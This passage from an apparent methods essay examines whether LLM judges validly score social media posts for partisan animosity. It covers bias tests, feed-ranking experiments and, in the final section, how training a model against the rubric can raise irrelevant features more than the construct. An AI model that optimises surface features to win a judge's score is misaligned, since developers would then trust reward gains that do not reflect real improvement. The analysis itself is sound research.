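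Scores can also correlate well with a questionnaire and still be too high or too low. In *From direct scoring to cue integration*, Yang and Li (2026) asked 374 people to describe which characters in a picture resembled them, and had a language model score the answers directly. The scores preserved some of the questionnaire's ranking, especially for extraversion, but on average they estimated the questionnaire scores less accurately than giving everyone the mean. Suppose three people score 2, 3 and 4 on a questionnaire and the judge gives them 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is 1, but every score is three points too high. This error wouldn't change a ranking, but it could change which scores pass a fixed threshold like Piccardi and colleagues' four out of eight.

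Political posts are more like the consultation submissions than like diaries, because their authors write for an audience, often on behalf of an organisation, and without being asked how they feel. None of these studies compared text scores for partisan animosity with authors' thermometer ratings, but a correlation as high as 0.42 for a single post would be surprising. A platform that claims only to rank posts by what they express doesn't need that correlation, but it does need coders who can disagree with its codebook.

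## Whether the rubric separates groups of texts that are known to differ

A known-groups test is another outside check on a rubric, besides coders who can disagree with the codebook. The classic example is Thurstone and Chave's comparison of church members with people who didn't attend church.

Researchers usually report the result of such a test as an effect size, Cohen's d:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation within the groups

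Suppose non-attenders average 60 on hostility to the church and members average 30, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. Then d = (60 − 30)/15 = 2. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen non-attender scores higher than a randomly chosen member 92 per cent of the time. With a d of 0.5, the figure would be 64 per cent.

### Which texts are known to differ

Thurstone and Chave could find out who went to church without looking at anyone's answers. Posts don't come with that kind of independent information, so a developer needs evidence for grouping them that doesn't come from the rubric, the judge or coders trained on the codebook.

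Writers' own thermometer ratings are evidence about the writers rather than about each post. People who dislike their opponents also write about road repairs, and in *Reproducibility is not construct validity* the gap between text and survey measures depended on the type of organisation. Moderators' decisions do concern posts, but if moderators mostly remove obvious abuse, a judge could match their decisions by detecting swear words.

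Readers from the party a post is about are a better source, provided they haven't seen the codebook. They could mark the posts that express dislike of people like them. A developer could also commission posts by asking partisans to write about the same news story twice, once showing their dislike and once keeping it out. These posts are easy to match on topic, length and style, but the writers will probably exaggerate their dislike, so I would want ordinary posts in the test too.

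*PoliticsBench* (2026), a role-play test of language models' political values, includes a small check of this kind. Three judges scored one clearly left-leaning response (average 50.1), one clearly right-leaning response (−62.3) and one balanced response (15.5). The standard deviations for the first two, 7.76 and 10.57, measure the spread between judgements of the same text. They give a d of about 12, which is larger than any attitude scale achieves between real groups of people, but it doesn't show how well the judges would separate many different left-leaning and right-leaning texts. The balanced response scored well above 0, so 0 on this scale doesn't mean neutral.

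Known-groups tests of converted attitude scales appear to be rare. Piccardi and colleagues relied on the earlier rubric's agreement with human judgement. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of hate speech, where researchers have tested judges on matched texts.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Suppose a developer compares 100 insulting posts from a partisan forum with 100 posts from a gardening group. A judge that flags any post containing "Democrat" or "Republican" will separate them almost perfectly. If the developer replaced the gardening posts with dry reports about Congress, that judge would no longer separate the two groups, but a judge that flags anger still would.

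Matched pairs rule out more of these shortcuts. Here is an invented pair:

- "The Democrats who wrote this budget are a disgrace."
- "This budget that the Democrats wrote is a disgrace."

Both sentences have nine words, cover the same topic and party, and are about equally angry. Only the first expresses dislike of partisans, so a judge that relies on those shared features instead will score them alike. The developer also needs pairs that keep the dislike and change the tone, such as "I can't stand Democrats!!!" and "I have yet to meet a Democrat whose company I would choose." Both should get a yes for partisan animosity.

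Length and tone deserve this care because they affect judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how much irrelevant features, including length, sentiment, gender and race, sway a judge's decisions. Most of the judges it tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model, were highly susceptible to several of these features.

Editing a text doesn't guarantee that only the construct changes. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four language models 2,438 pairs of film reviews that crowd workers had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment. The models' accuracy was 0.78 to 0.90 on reviews edited from negative to positive, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 on the others. The models explained their shared errors by citing leftover negativity or sarcasm, which may have been there. A developer who turns a hostile post into a harmless one should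 therefore ask readers whether the hostility is gone.

Such pairs are useful to the extent that they rule out shortcuts. Scoring them jointly rather than one text at a time makes little difference. DeepSeek Flash, for example, got both reviews right in 87.7 per cent of pairs, close to the 87.9 per cent obtained by multiplying its accuracy on the originals (0.955) by its accuracy on the edited versions (0.920).

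### When a line is easier to trigger for one group

A rubric can separate hostile posts from harmless ones and still be stricter with one party's posts. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, which means that an item is easier to trigger for one group than for another at the same level of the construct. A difference in how often two groups trigger the item isn't enough to show this, since one group may have more of the construct.

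The usual test is a logistic regression for each rubric line:

logit P = b₀ + b₁θ + b₂ × group + b₃ × θ × group

P is the probability that the judge answers yes, and logit P is the logarithm of P/(1 − P). As in the item response models above, θ is the amount of the attribute in the text, here dislike of opposing partisans. Group is 0 for posts about Republicans and 1 for posts about Democrats. If b₂ and b₃ are both 0, posts with the same θ have the same probability of a yes on this line of the rubric, whichever party they are about.

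The following probabilities use invented coefficients, b₀ = −1 and b₁ = 1.5:

| Dislike in the post (θ) | About Republicans | About Democrats, b₂ = 0.8, b₃ = 0 | About Democrats, b₂ = 0.8, b₃ = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

With b₃ at 0, the odds of a yes are about 2.2 times (e^0.8) as high for posts about Democrats as for equally hostile posts in the comparison group. With b₃ at −0.6, the judge is more likely to flag mild posts about Democrats than equally mild comparison posts, but less likely to flag very hostile ones. The curves cross where 0.8 − 0.6θ = 0, at θ = 1.33. The two errors could cancel when averaged over a whole feed, making the flag rates look fair.

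To run the test, a developer fits the equation with θ alone, adds the group term and then the interaction, and checks whether each addition improves the fit by more than chance would. Finding θ is the hard part. For questionnaires, researchers normally use each person's score on the other items, but that works badly here if the judge has the same bias on all eight lines. A post about Democrats with four yeses would then contain less dislike than a post about Republicans with four yeses, so matching on the count would compare unlike posts and hide the bias. The developer needs a θ that doesn't come from the judge, for example from coders who read the posts with the party names blacked out.

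Another solution is to write one sentence, change only the group it mentions, and treat θ as equal for every version.

### Tests that change only the target

Wang and Song tested this separation with HateCheck, a published set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. They used 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 not, and filled in each one for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. All four models they ran in September 2026 scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful sentences and accuracy on harmless ones.

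Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than it missed the same sentences about the other six groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points. Hy4 judged "I really can't stand women like you" to be personal dislike, but called the same sentence hate speech when it was about trans people.

An error like this barely changes overall accuracy. If a model misses 8.3 percentage points more of the hateful sentences about one of seven groups, its miss rate across all groups rises by about 1.2 points and its balanced accuracy falls by 0.6 points.

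Wang and Song argue that the models apply a different concept of hate to women. Hy4 missed 30 templates for women. In 22 of them, its explanation treated the sentence as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but its explanation for at least one other version of the template cited group membership. These explanations are weaker evidence than the error rates, since a model's stated reason may not be what led to its answer.

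They also put HateCheck's definition, which lists sex and gender identity, into the prompt. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. So adding a definition may not remove a bias, and it can create one against groups it leaves out.

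On the harmless sentences, however, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of those about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about any other group, a gap of at least 6.8 points. Much of this gap came from differences in the sentences HateCheck includes for each group. On matched templates, the excess was only 3.6 points. Of the model's 13 false alarms on sentences about Black people, 8 involved slurs that members of a group use about themselves, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups.

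Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) come closer to a full test of differential item functioning in *Rating the Raters*. They gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the exact wording of a ten-item hate speech questionnaire. The study shows what happens when model judges replace human raters, though the questionnaire isn't a converted scale, because its designers always meant it for rating comments.

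For 5,990 comments, they fixed θ and the difficulty of each item at values estimated from human ratings, then estimated how much each model's threshold shifted for comments about each of 14 groups. This shift corresponds to b₂, and their statistical model has no b₃. Of the 126 shifts, 82 were statistically significant. Every model had a lower threshold for hate in comments about Muslims, and most had a higher threshold in comments about gay people.

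Their θ comes from ratings by people who could see which group a comment was about. A shift therefore means the model differs from human raters, and either could be biased. With nearly 6,000 comments, even small shifts can be statistically significant.

The same method can compare model judges with people item by item. The models were generally less ready than people to say that a comment dehumanized a group or called for violence or genocide, but more ready to label it "hate speech" overall. The items differed in difficulty for models and people even though the wording was identical, so a developer who copies a scale's items into a rubric can't assume that their difficulties will stay the same.

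### Dialect, language and party

Older toxicity classifiers were known to flag African American English too often. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested newer models on 2,019 tweets in that dialect, each paired with a crowd worker's version in Standard American English. The models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including rudeness and aggression.

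All three models gave the Standard English versions better ratings. The d for how articulate a tweet was ranged from 0.59 to 0.69. Here d is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences, so it isn't directly comparable with a d between two groups of people. Some of the gap on rudeness may be real, since someone rewriting a tweet can unintentionally soften it. But a rubric line that depends on name-calling or emotion could easily have the same bias.

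The gaps mostly grew when a model rated both versions in one prompt. For DeepSeek-V3, d rose by 52 per cent on average. Piccardi and colleagues' software sent posts to GPT-3.5 in batches to reduce the number of requests. If a batch puts several posts into one prompt, the judge can compare them, so a developer should test the rubric with the batching that the platform will use.

The rubric needs to be tested separately in each language. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to texts in languages with little training data. We can't tell from those results whether an animosity rubric would flag such texts too often or too rarely.

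Party labels change scores too. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) changed only the party named in 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Across four models, all now old, naming the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. In the original experiment with human coders, only those two party names affected the labels, but the models' labels also changed with the names of the two centrist parties.

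This isn't necessarily an error. A promise of "a modern and objective immigration policy" may well mean something different coming from the Freedom Party, and a reader who knows Austrian politics would use that knowledge. The developer has to decide whether the rubric scores the words alone or the words as said by a particular party. If it scores the words alone, the judge shouldn't see the author's name. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that four models agreed closely on 4,800 statements when they didn't know the source, but agreed much less when the prompt named one.

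*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports how often models flagged posts aimed at Democrats or Republicans as hateful when prompted with a left-wing or right-wing persona. In one of the larger models, left-wing personas flagged 64.9 per cent of posts aimed at Democrats, and right-wing personas flagged 49.0 per cent. For posts aimed at Republicans, the figures were 55.5 and 68.0 per cent. A platform wouldn't normally give its judge a persona, so these figures show how far the threshold for flagging can move rather than what the default threshold is.

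### The gap between Republican and Democratic feeds

Piccardi and colleagues flagged 34.25 per cent of political posts in Republicans' feeds and 28.54 per cent in Democrats'. This 5.7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error is about 1.2 points, given 425 Republicans and 831 Democrats and assuming a standard deviation of 20 points between participants.

A real difference and a biased judge could both produce these figures, as two invented accounts show:

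| Account | Feeds | Posts that deserve a flag | Flagged among those | Flagged among the rest | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | Republican | 34.6% | 80% | 10% | 34% |
| | Democratic | 26.5% | 80% | 10% | 29% |
| Biased judge | Republican | 30% | 80% | 14.6% | 34% |
| | Democratic | 30% | 80% | 6.5% | 29% |

The mix of topics could also explain the gap, as the mix of sentences did for GLM. GPT-3.5 found social distance more often than any other attitude, and the prompt for it mentions terms that increase insecurity. GPT-3.5 might therefore flag a crime story that expresses no wish to avoid the other party. If X recommends more crime stories to Republicans, their feeds would have more flags even if the judge treated every crime story alike.

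The posts came from X's "For You" feed, which the platform's algorithm fills with posts by other people, possibly including opponents of the participant's party. Even with a perfect judge, the gap would therefore describe what X recommended to Republicans and Democrats, not what they write.

To tell these explanations apart, a developer would first regroup the posts by the party they are about, because a judge's bias is more likely to depend on that than on whose feed the post appeared in. Coders from both parties would then rate a sample of posts with the party names hidden. Their ratings would serve as θ in the logistic test of each rubric line. If b₂ and b₃ were near 0 for every line and the coders also found more hostility in Republicans' feeds, the difference would be real. If the coders found equal hostility, a group effect would suggest that the line is biased, and a gap that disappeared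 within topics would suggest that the mix of posts produced it.

Swapping the party names and rescoring the posts would be easier, but it only works for some posts. "Republicans are liars" still makes sense with "Democrats" in its place. A post about what Republicans did in a particular vote becomes false, and if the judge detects this, its score may reflect the falsehood instead of the party.

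## Whether ranking by the rubric changes the attitudes the scale was built to measure

In Kane's terms, the last inference behind a feed-ranking rubric is that showing people fewer high-scoring posts lowers their own animosity. A platform that wants less hostile users may care more about whether this is true than about how its judge treats party names. It is also the best-tested inference, because researchers have run randomized experiments on it.

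### Seven versions of a mock feed

Jia and colleagues built PolitiFeed, a website that looked like a social media feed, and filled it with the Facebook posts their two coders had scored. In March 2023 they randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to seven groups of roughly 200. They asked six groups to read 60 political posts, which took about seven minutes, and the seventh group saw no feed.

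Three of the feeds used the coders' scores. One put high-scoring posts at the bottom, one replaced them with low-scoring posts, and one blurred them behind a content warning. The other three did not use the scores. An "engagement" feed ranked posts by shares, comments and reactions, to imitate what platforms usually do. A balanced feed mixed liberal and conservative sources, and a chronological feed ordered posts by date.

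The main outcome was the feeling thermometer for the other party, reversed so that a higher number means more animosity. The table compares each condition with the engagement feed:

| Condition | Difference in animosity (points out of 100) | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feed | −8.07 | 0.40 | <0.001 |
| High scores at the bottom | −4.97 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Chronological | −4.82 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
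| High scores replaced | −4.48 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Content warnings | −3.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Ideologically balanced | −0.95 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Ranking by the rubric and ranking by date both led to less animosity than ranking by engagement. The rubric's feed and the chronological feed differed by 0.17 points (d = 0.02), with a 95 per cent interval from about 4.7 points in the rubric's favour to 4.4 points against it, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. People who saw no political posts had the least animosity.

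Jia and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but the printed p-values look uncorrected. For the downranking feed, the estimate of 4.97 divided by its standard error of 2.11 is 2.36, which gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.02. Correcting for all 21 pairs of conditions leaves only two significant differences, both involving the group that saw no feed.

A replication makes the result more convincing. In June 2023, 558 new participants saw an engagement feed, a feed downranked by the coders' scores, or a feed downranked by GPT-4's scores. Average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the coders' version and 69.3 with GPT-4's. Both reductions were statistically significant, with a d of 0.27 for the coders' version and 0.25 for GPT-4's. So ranking by the rubric probably lowers animosity compared with an engagement feed, at least for the few minutes until people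 answer the questions.

The first study also measured support for undemocratic practices. No feed changed it detectably. The replication left this outcome out.

### Ten days on X

Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign and had them install a browser extension that could re-sort the "For You" feed as it loaded. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for the next seven.

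The study had two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved posts that expressed four or more of the eight attitudes far down the feed. In the second, with 529 people, it added such posts, which X had recommended to other participants with the same political leaning.

The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more of them rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Answers to questions that the extension placed in the feed were similar, at 3.24 degrees warmer and 2.56 colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2.11 degrees to three years of rising polarization in the United States. By the same conversion, the interval runs from about two and a half months to almost six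 years.

Participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. About three-quarters said the extension had made no difference to their experience, and a classifier trained on their comments could not distinguish the treatment groups from the controls.

The feeds affected emotions too. On scales from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of the posts reported 5.05 points less anger and 3.68 points less sadness while scrolling. People who saw more reported 5.13 points more anger and 4.38 points more sadness. Calm and excitement didn't change. The day after the experiment, there was no significant difference in how often people remembered feeling any of these emotions, but the change in feelings towards the other party remained. That suggests the thermometer measured more than a passing mood. However, the later emotion questions offered only five answers and asked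 about the whole week, so they may have missed a small change.

The two experiments changed exposure in opposite directions and by very different amounts. Before the intervention, the average participant viewed 158 posts a day, of which 10.6 per cent, or about 17, met the threshold. A 91.2 per cent cut removes about 15 of these a day, while a 23.1 per cent increase adds about 4. If every flagged post had the same effect, adding 4 should have cooled feelings by roughly 0.6 degrees, not 2.48. Sampling error could explain the difference, since 0.6 is inside the interval. The inserted posts also came from the highest-scoring ones available, so they may have been worse than the typical post the other experiment pushed down.

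In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that three of the eight attitudes in people's feeds predicted colder feelings at the end: partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and biased evaluation of politicized facts. For partisan animosity, the middle of the interval implies that a participant whose share of such posts was 10 percentage points higher ended up about 0.8 degrees colder. The attitudes about undemocratic practices, violence and undemocratic candidates were not among the predictors.

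This analysis can't show which attitudes matter, because nobody randomized them separately, the extension moved all eight up or down together, and X may show more hostile posts to people who are already becoming more hostile. The analysis does give one small hint that content matters as well as tone. The prompt for opposition to bipartisanship predicted colder feelings even though it contains only a definition and no emotional vocabulary, while the prompt for social distance, which mentions hate and insecurity, did not.

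Piccardi and colleagues also asked participants about the seven other attitudes in the original survey. After correction for the number of tests, neither experiment had a significant effect on any of them.

### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that was larger and much longer than the one on X but did not use the eight-attitude rubric. It tested five other ranking systems on Facebook, Reddit and X, three of them chosen through a competition. The 9,386 participants kept a browser extension installed for at least a week, and many kept it for the full six months around the 2024 election. Each person got one of the five ranking systems or the platforms' usual feeds.

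The polarization index combined two gaps: how much warmer people felt towards their own party's voters than towards the other party's, and how much more comfortable they were with friends from their own party. The index fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankers, a statistically significant but very small drop.

| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
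|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Raised constructive posts and lowered insults, threats, outrage and the like | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised constructive posts only | −0.015 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties should value | −0.011 |

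Only the first two rankers had significant effects of their own, and the differences between rankers are too small to order them with any confidence.

On the thermometer, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.48 degrees, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1 degrees on X, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party, whereas about half of the change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own side.

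The rankers had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence (an estimated rise of 0.020 standard deviations, interval −0.015 to 0.055) or on well-being. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Answers to a question in the feed about feeling angry, sad or disgusted showed no change, though few people responded.

### Why a useful effect is weak evidence about the score

The experiments with the rubric randomly assigned people to feeds, so it is reasonable to conclude that the feeds changed how people felt. Concluding that the score measures antidemocratic attitudes also requires assuming that a score measuring something else would not have had the same effect.

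Lowering partisan animosity doesn't seem to show that a rubric measures it. A post's date doesn't indicate its attitude to democracy, yet sorting by date lowered animosity in the mock feed by 4.8 points, against 5.0 for the rubric. Add News, which picks posts by outlet and topic without scoring hostility, lowered polarization as much as the ranker that penalizes insults and threats.

Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on polarization from giving people chronological feeds, whereas Piccardi and colleagues found an effect from ranking feeds on X by the rubric. So ranking by the rubric may affect polarization in a way that sorting by date doesn't. But the platforms, years and participants were different, and no field experiment has compared the two methods directly.

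The most obvious rival explanation is that any change in attitudes comes from showing people fewer angry posts. Hostile posts about the other party are often angry, so a filter that pushed down angry posts would move many of the same ones. This objection is especially strong against Jia and colleagues' version, because emotion adds to the score on every line of the rubric. Piccardi and colleagues dropped that factor, but their judge's scores may still have depended partly on anger. Their finding that people felt less angry fits both explanations, since seeing fewer of either kind of post would be expected to reduce anger.

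Another possibility is that people saw less politics. Before the intervention, 32 per cent of the posts participants viewed on X were political, and about a third of those met the rubric's threshold. If the posts that moved up were a typical mix of the rest, pushing the flagged ones down would have cut the political share of the feed to about 25 per cent. The control group kept its original feed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reducing hostility from the effect of reducing politics. In Jia and colleagues' first study, the group that saw no political posts had the lowest animosity.

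Their replication gives another reason not to infer validity from the effect on readers. On the test posts, GPT-4 and the coders agreed slightly less than chance would predict on undemocratic practices, but feeds based on the two sets of scores produced almost the same average animosity, 69.3 and 69.0. The effect evidently didn't depend on scoring that item correctly, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4 scored it correctly.

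The same scores can also have different effects depending on how they are used. The downranking feed and the content warnings both used the coders' scores, but the warnings, which blurred posts, had no clear effect overall and seemed to work far less well for Republicans. Participants in the warning condition were also much more likely to feel that the site threatened free speech. An effect on readers therefore doesn't validate the scores, because it also depends on what the feed does with them.

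Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the effect should count. Let V be the hypothesis that the score tracks the named attitudes in posts, and T the hypothesis that it mostly tracks tone. Then

odds of V after the result = odds of V before × P(result | V) / P(result | T)

Suppose V and T start out equally likely, and the chance of seeing warmer feelings is 0.8 under V and 0.7 under T. These numbers are invented, but the two chances should be close, because removing angry posts would probably warm feelings too. Seeing warmer feelings would then raise the probability of V only from 50 to 53 per cent. A result that was much harder to explain by tone would raise it more. For example, if the rubric clearly beat an anger filter, and the chance of that was 0.6 under V and 0.05 under T, the probability of V would rise from 50 to 92 per cent.

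### The missing effect on undemocratic practices

Jia and colleagues explain the missing effect by arguing that support for undemocratic practices is harder to change with a short intervention than animosity is. The megastudy that supplied the eight attitudes partly supports this, since nearly all its treatments lowered animosity. But its short footage of collapsing democracies lowered support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points, so a brief treatment can work if it addresses the subject directly.

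The mock-feed experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. With about 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 18.5 points, the difference between two feeds has a standard error of about 1.9, so the experiment would miss a true fall of 4.7 points more than a quarter of the time. Support also had little room to fall, because it averaged only 15.6 out of 100.

A simpler explanation for the missing effect is that the feeds contained almost no posts supporting undemocratic practices. The coders gave 99 per cent of the test posts the lowest rating on this measure. At that rate, a feed of 60 posts contains on average 0.6 posts with any such support, so moving them to the bottom changes very little. If so, the missing effect is not evidence of how readers respond to such posts, because hardly anyone read one.

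Longer exposure doesn't seem to have helped either, although the evidence is indirect. A week of altered feeds on X had no significant effect on any of the seven other attitudes. Stray and colleagues didn't ask about undemocratic practices, but six months of their rankers didn't change support for violence. Their interval rules out a fall as large as the average fall in polarization. These results would be expected if animosity and antidemocratic attitudes are largely separate, as the survey evidence suggested.

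These results limit what a platform can claim about its users, but they don't show that the rubric fails to measure undemocratic content in posts. Ranking by a perfectly accurate score could leave readers' views unchanged, because reading that one's party should ignore the courts may not persuade anyone. Jia and colleagues call their system a "democratic attitude feed", but partisan animosity is the only one of the eight attitudes it has been shown to change. The journal version of the experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), has a more accurate title because it omits antidemocratic attitudes, although the abstract still describes the posts in terms of both antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity.

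### What a platform could say in reply

A platform might answer that it is running a feed and has no interest in psychometrics. If ranking by the score makes people a little warmer towards their opponents, it hardly matters to the platform whether the score responds to animosity, anger or something nobody has named. Similarly, a drug can be worth prescribing before anyone knows how it works.

The reply is a good one if the claim is only that ranking by this score on X, during an election campaign, made partisans about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party a day later. An experiment on users is better evidence that a feed helps them than any amount of agreement with coders.

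Platforms are likely to want more than that. A platform that tells a user it demoted a post for being antidemocratic is making a claim about the post, which a reader's thermometer rating can't support. A politician whose angry speech about hospital closures was demoted could fairly object that the average user's feelings are irrelevant.

Not knowing why the ranking works also makes it hard to tell where else it will work. The present results fit three explanations, each of which would lead a developer to build a different feed. If the benefit comes from less anger in the feed, the developer could use a cheaper filter and stop penalizing calm political disagreement. If it comes from less politics, the rubric does unnecessary damage by singling out some political posts when demoting any of them would work as well. If it comes from less hostility towards opponents, the developer should keep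 the rubric items on animosity and check that the judge also catches polite contempt.

### Comparing the rubric with an anger filter

To decide between them, a researcher would need to compare the rubric with an equally strong filter for emotion alone. The filter could use the same judge and ask only how angry or outraged a post sounds, regardless of the target. It should ignore gratitude and excitement, because the rubric would too easily outperform a filter that also ranked cheerful posts lower.

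"Equally strong" means that both filters push down the same number of political posts for each person, by the same distance. Otherwise one filter might have a larger effect just because it moved more posts. A third group should have randomly chosen political posts pushed down in the same numbers, to show how much of the benefit comes from seeing less politics. A fourth group would keep the original feed.

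Stray and colleagues' Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the closest thing anyone has tried, but it is a poor substitute. Moral outrage accounts for only one-eighteenth of its negative weight. The rest goes to attributes such as stereotyping, threats, insults and attacks on people's identity, several of which overlap with partisan animosity. It also ranks constructive posts higher, and it was never tested against the eight-attitude rubric.

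Comparing the rubric with the anger filter in real feeds would take a lot of people. Suppose the anger filter also pushes down three-quarters of the posts that the rubric pushes down. If demoting each of the rubric's posts contributes equally to its 2.11-degree benefit, and demoting the anger filter's other posts contributes nothing, the rubric's advantage comes from the remaining quarter and is about 0.5 degrees. The experiment on X, with 727 people, estimated its effect with a standard error of about 1 degree. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting half a degree, the rubric and anger groups would need about 20,000 people in total.

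A mock feed would be much cheaper, because the researcher can choose posts on which the two filters disagree. People who had never seen the codebook would first sort posts by whether they express dislike of opposing partisans and whether they sound angry. Participants would then read a feed of ordinary political posts mixed with one of these four kinds:

| | Angry | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| **Dislikes opposing partisans** | "I can't stand these people!" | "I would rather not have them as neighbours." |
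| **Does not** | "Insulin prices are an outrage!" | "The committee meets on Tuesday." |

If calm posts that express dislike of the other party make readers feel colder towards it, readers are responding to something that an anger filter would miss. If angry posts about insulin have the same effect, an angry tone is enough to cause it. If only posts that express dislike angrily have an effect, the emotion factor belongs in the rubric but should count only when the emotion is aimed at opponents.

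About 500 people would be enough to detect an overall effect of dislike as large as the 0.25 in the earlier mock feeds, and about 2,000 would be enough to detect an effect half that size. The same study could add a group whose feed contains a dozen calm posts in favour of ignoring court rulings or rejecting lost elections, and ask afterwards about undemocratic practices. That would show whether such posts influence readers who see them, which a feed averaging fewer than one such post could not show.

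Because people would have sorted the posts, a clear result for dislike would not show whether the judge can find such posts in an ordinary feed. The field comparison would have to test that, and by then the researcher would know which posts to look for and roughly how large an effect to expect.

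## What training against the rubric does to its validity

Training a language model against the rubric changes the texts that the judge scores, whereas ranking a feed does not. Suppose a judge and a group of coders score a thousand human posts for partisan animosity, and their scores correlate at .75. That correlation is specific to those posts, because it depends on how often dislike of opponents appeared in them alongside whatever the judge responds to, such as insults or exclamation marks. Training favours any text that earns a good score, including texts in which dislike of opponents and those features no longer occur together.

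This is a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. How badly the correlation breaks down depends on how the developer uses the score.

### Picking the best of several drafts

The gentlest method is to have a model write several drafts and keep the one with the best score. For an animosity rubric the best draft is the least hostile one, so let S be the reward (the rubric score with its sign reversed) and T the construct, here freedom from hostility. Standardise both, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the model's drafts. If they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, a draft with reward s has an expected T of r × s. Selection therefore gives

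gain in T = r × gain in S

The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average. If the rubric score correlates with the construct at r = .75, the construct rises by 0.75 times as much, or 1.32 standard deviations.

Everything else the judge responds to rises too. Let N stand for all of it combined, uncorrelated with T, so that S = rT + √(1 − r²)N. N correlates with S at √(1 − .75²) = .66, so N rises by 0.66 × 1.77 = 1.17 standard deviations.

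| Drafts | Gain in reward | Gain in construct | Gain in irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.88 | 1.66 |

This is fairly encouraging, since the construct keeps rising at a fixed rate. But the .75 has to hold among the model's own drafts, and a validation study on human posts can't show that. The straight-line relation also has to hold far out in the tail. The best of 100 drafts usually scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and only about six in a thousand validation posts would score higher than that.

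### Changing what the model writes

Training can produce texts that the original model would almost never have written. Let the reward be T + N, the construct plus an irrelevant feature. Under Jia and colleagues' rubric, T could be the removal of dislike for opposing partisans, and N the removal of exclamation marks and emotional words. Raising either has a cost, partly because the penalty term in training holds the model near its starting point. If each cost grows with the square of the change, training maximises

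T + N − (a/2)T² − (b/2)N²

The maximum is at T = 1/a and N = 1/b, so the construct's share of the gain in reward is b/(a + b). If T is four times as hard to raise as N, then a = 4b and the share is one fifth. With b = 1, N rises by 1 and T by 0.25, so the reward rises by 1.25, five times as much as the construct. Halving the penalty doubles both gains and leaves the share at one fifth.

The quadratic penalty is a simplification, but it has a basis in the penalty usually used in training, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of texts has moved from the old one. Shifting a normally distributed feature by μ adds μ²/(2σ²) to the divergence, where σ² is the feature's variance in the original model's texts, so the same shift is penalized less when those texts already vary a lot on the feature. If N has four times the variance of T, shifting T incurs four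 times the penalty of shifting N by the same amount. T then correlates with the reward at 1/√5, or .45, among the original model's texts, and the square of that correlation is the same one fifth.

On these assumptions, a developer could estimate the construct's share before training by squaring the correlation across the model's own drafts. Squaring the .75 from human posts would give 56 per cent, which could be far too high because people differ a great deal in how they feel about the other party. But an assistant model that is polite by default probably varies much more in punctuation than in hostility.

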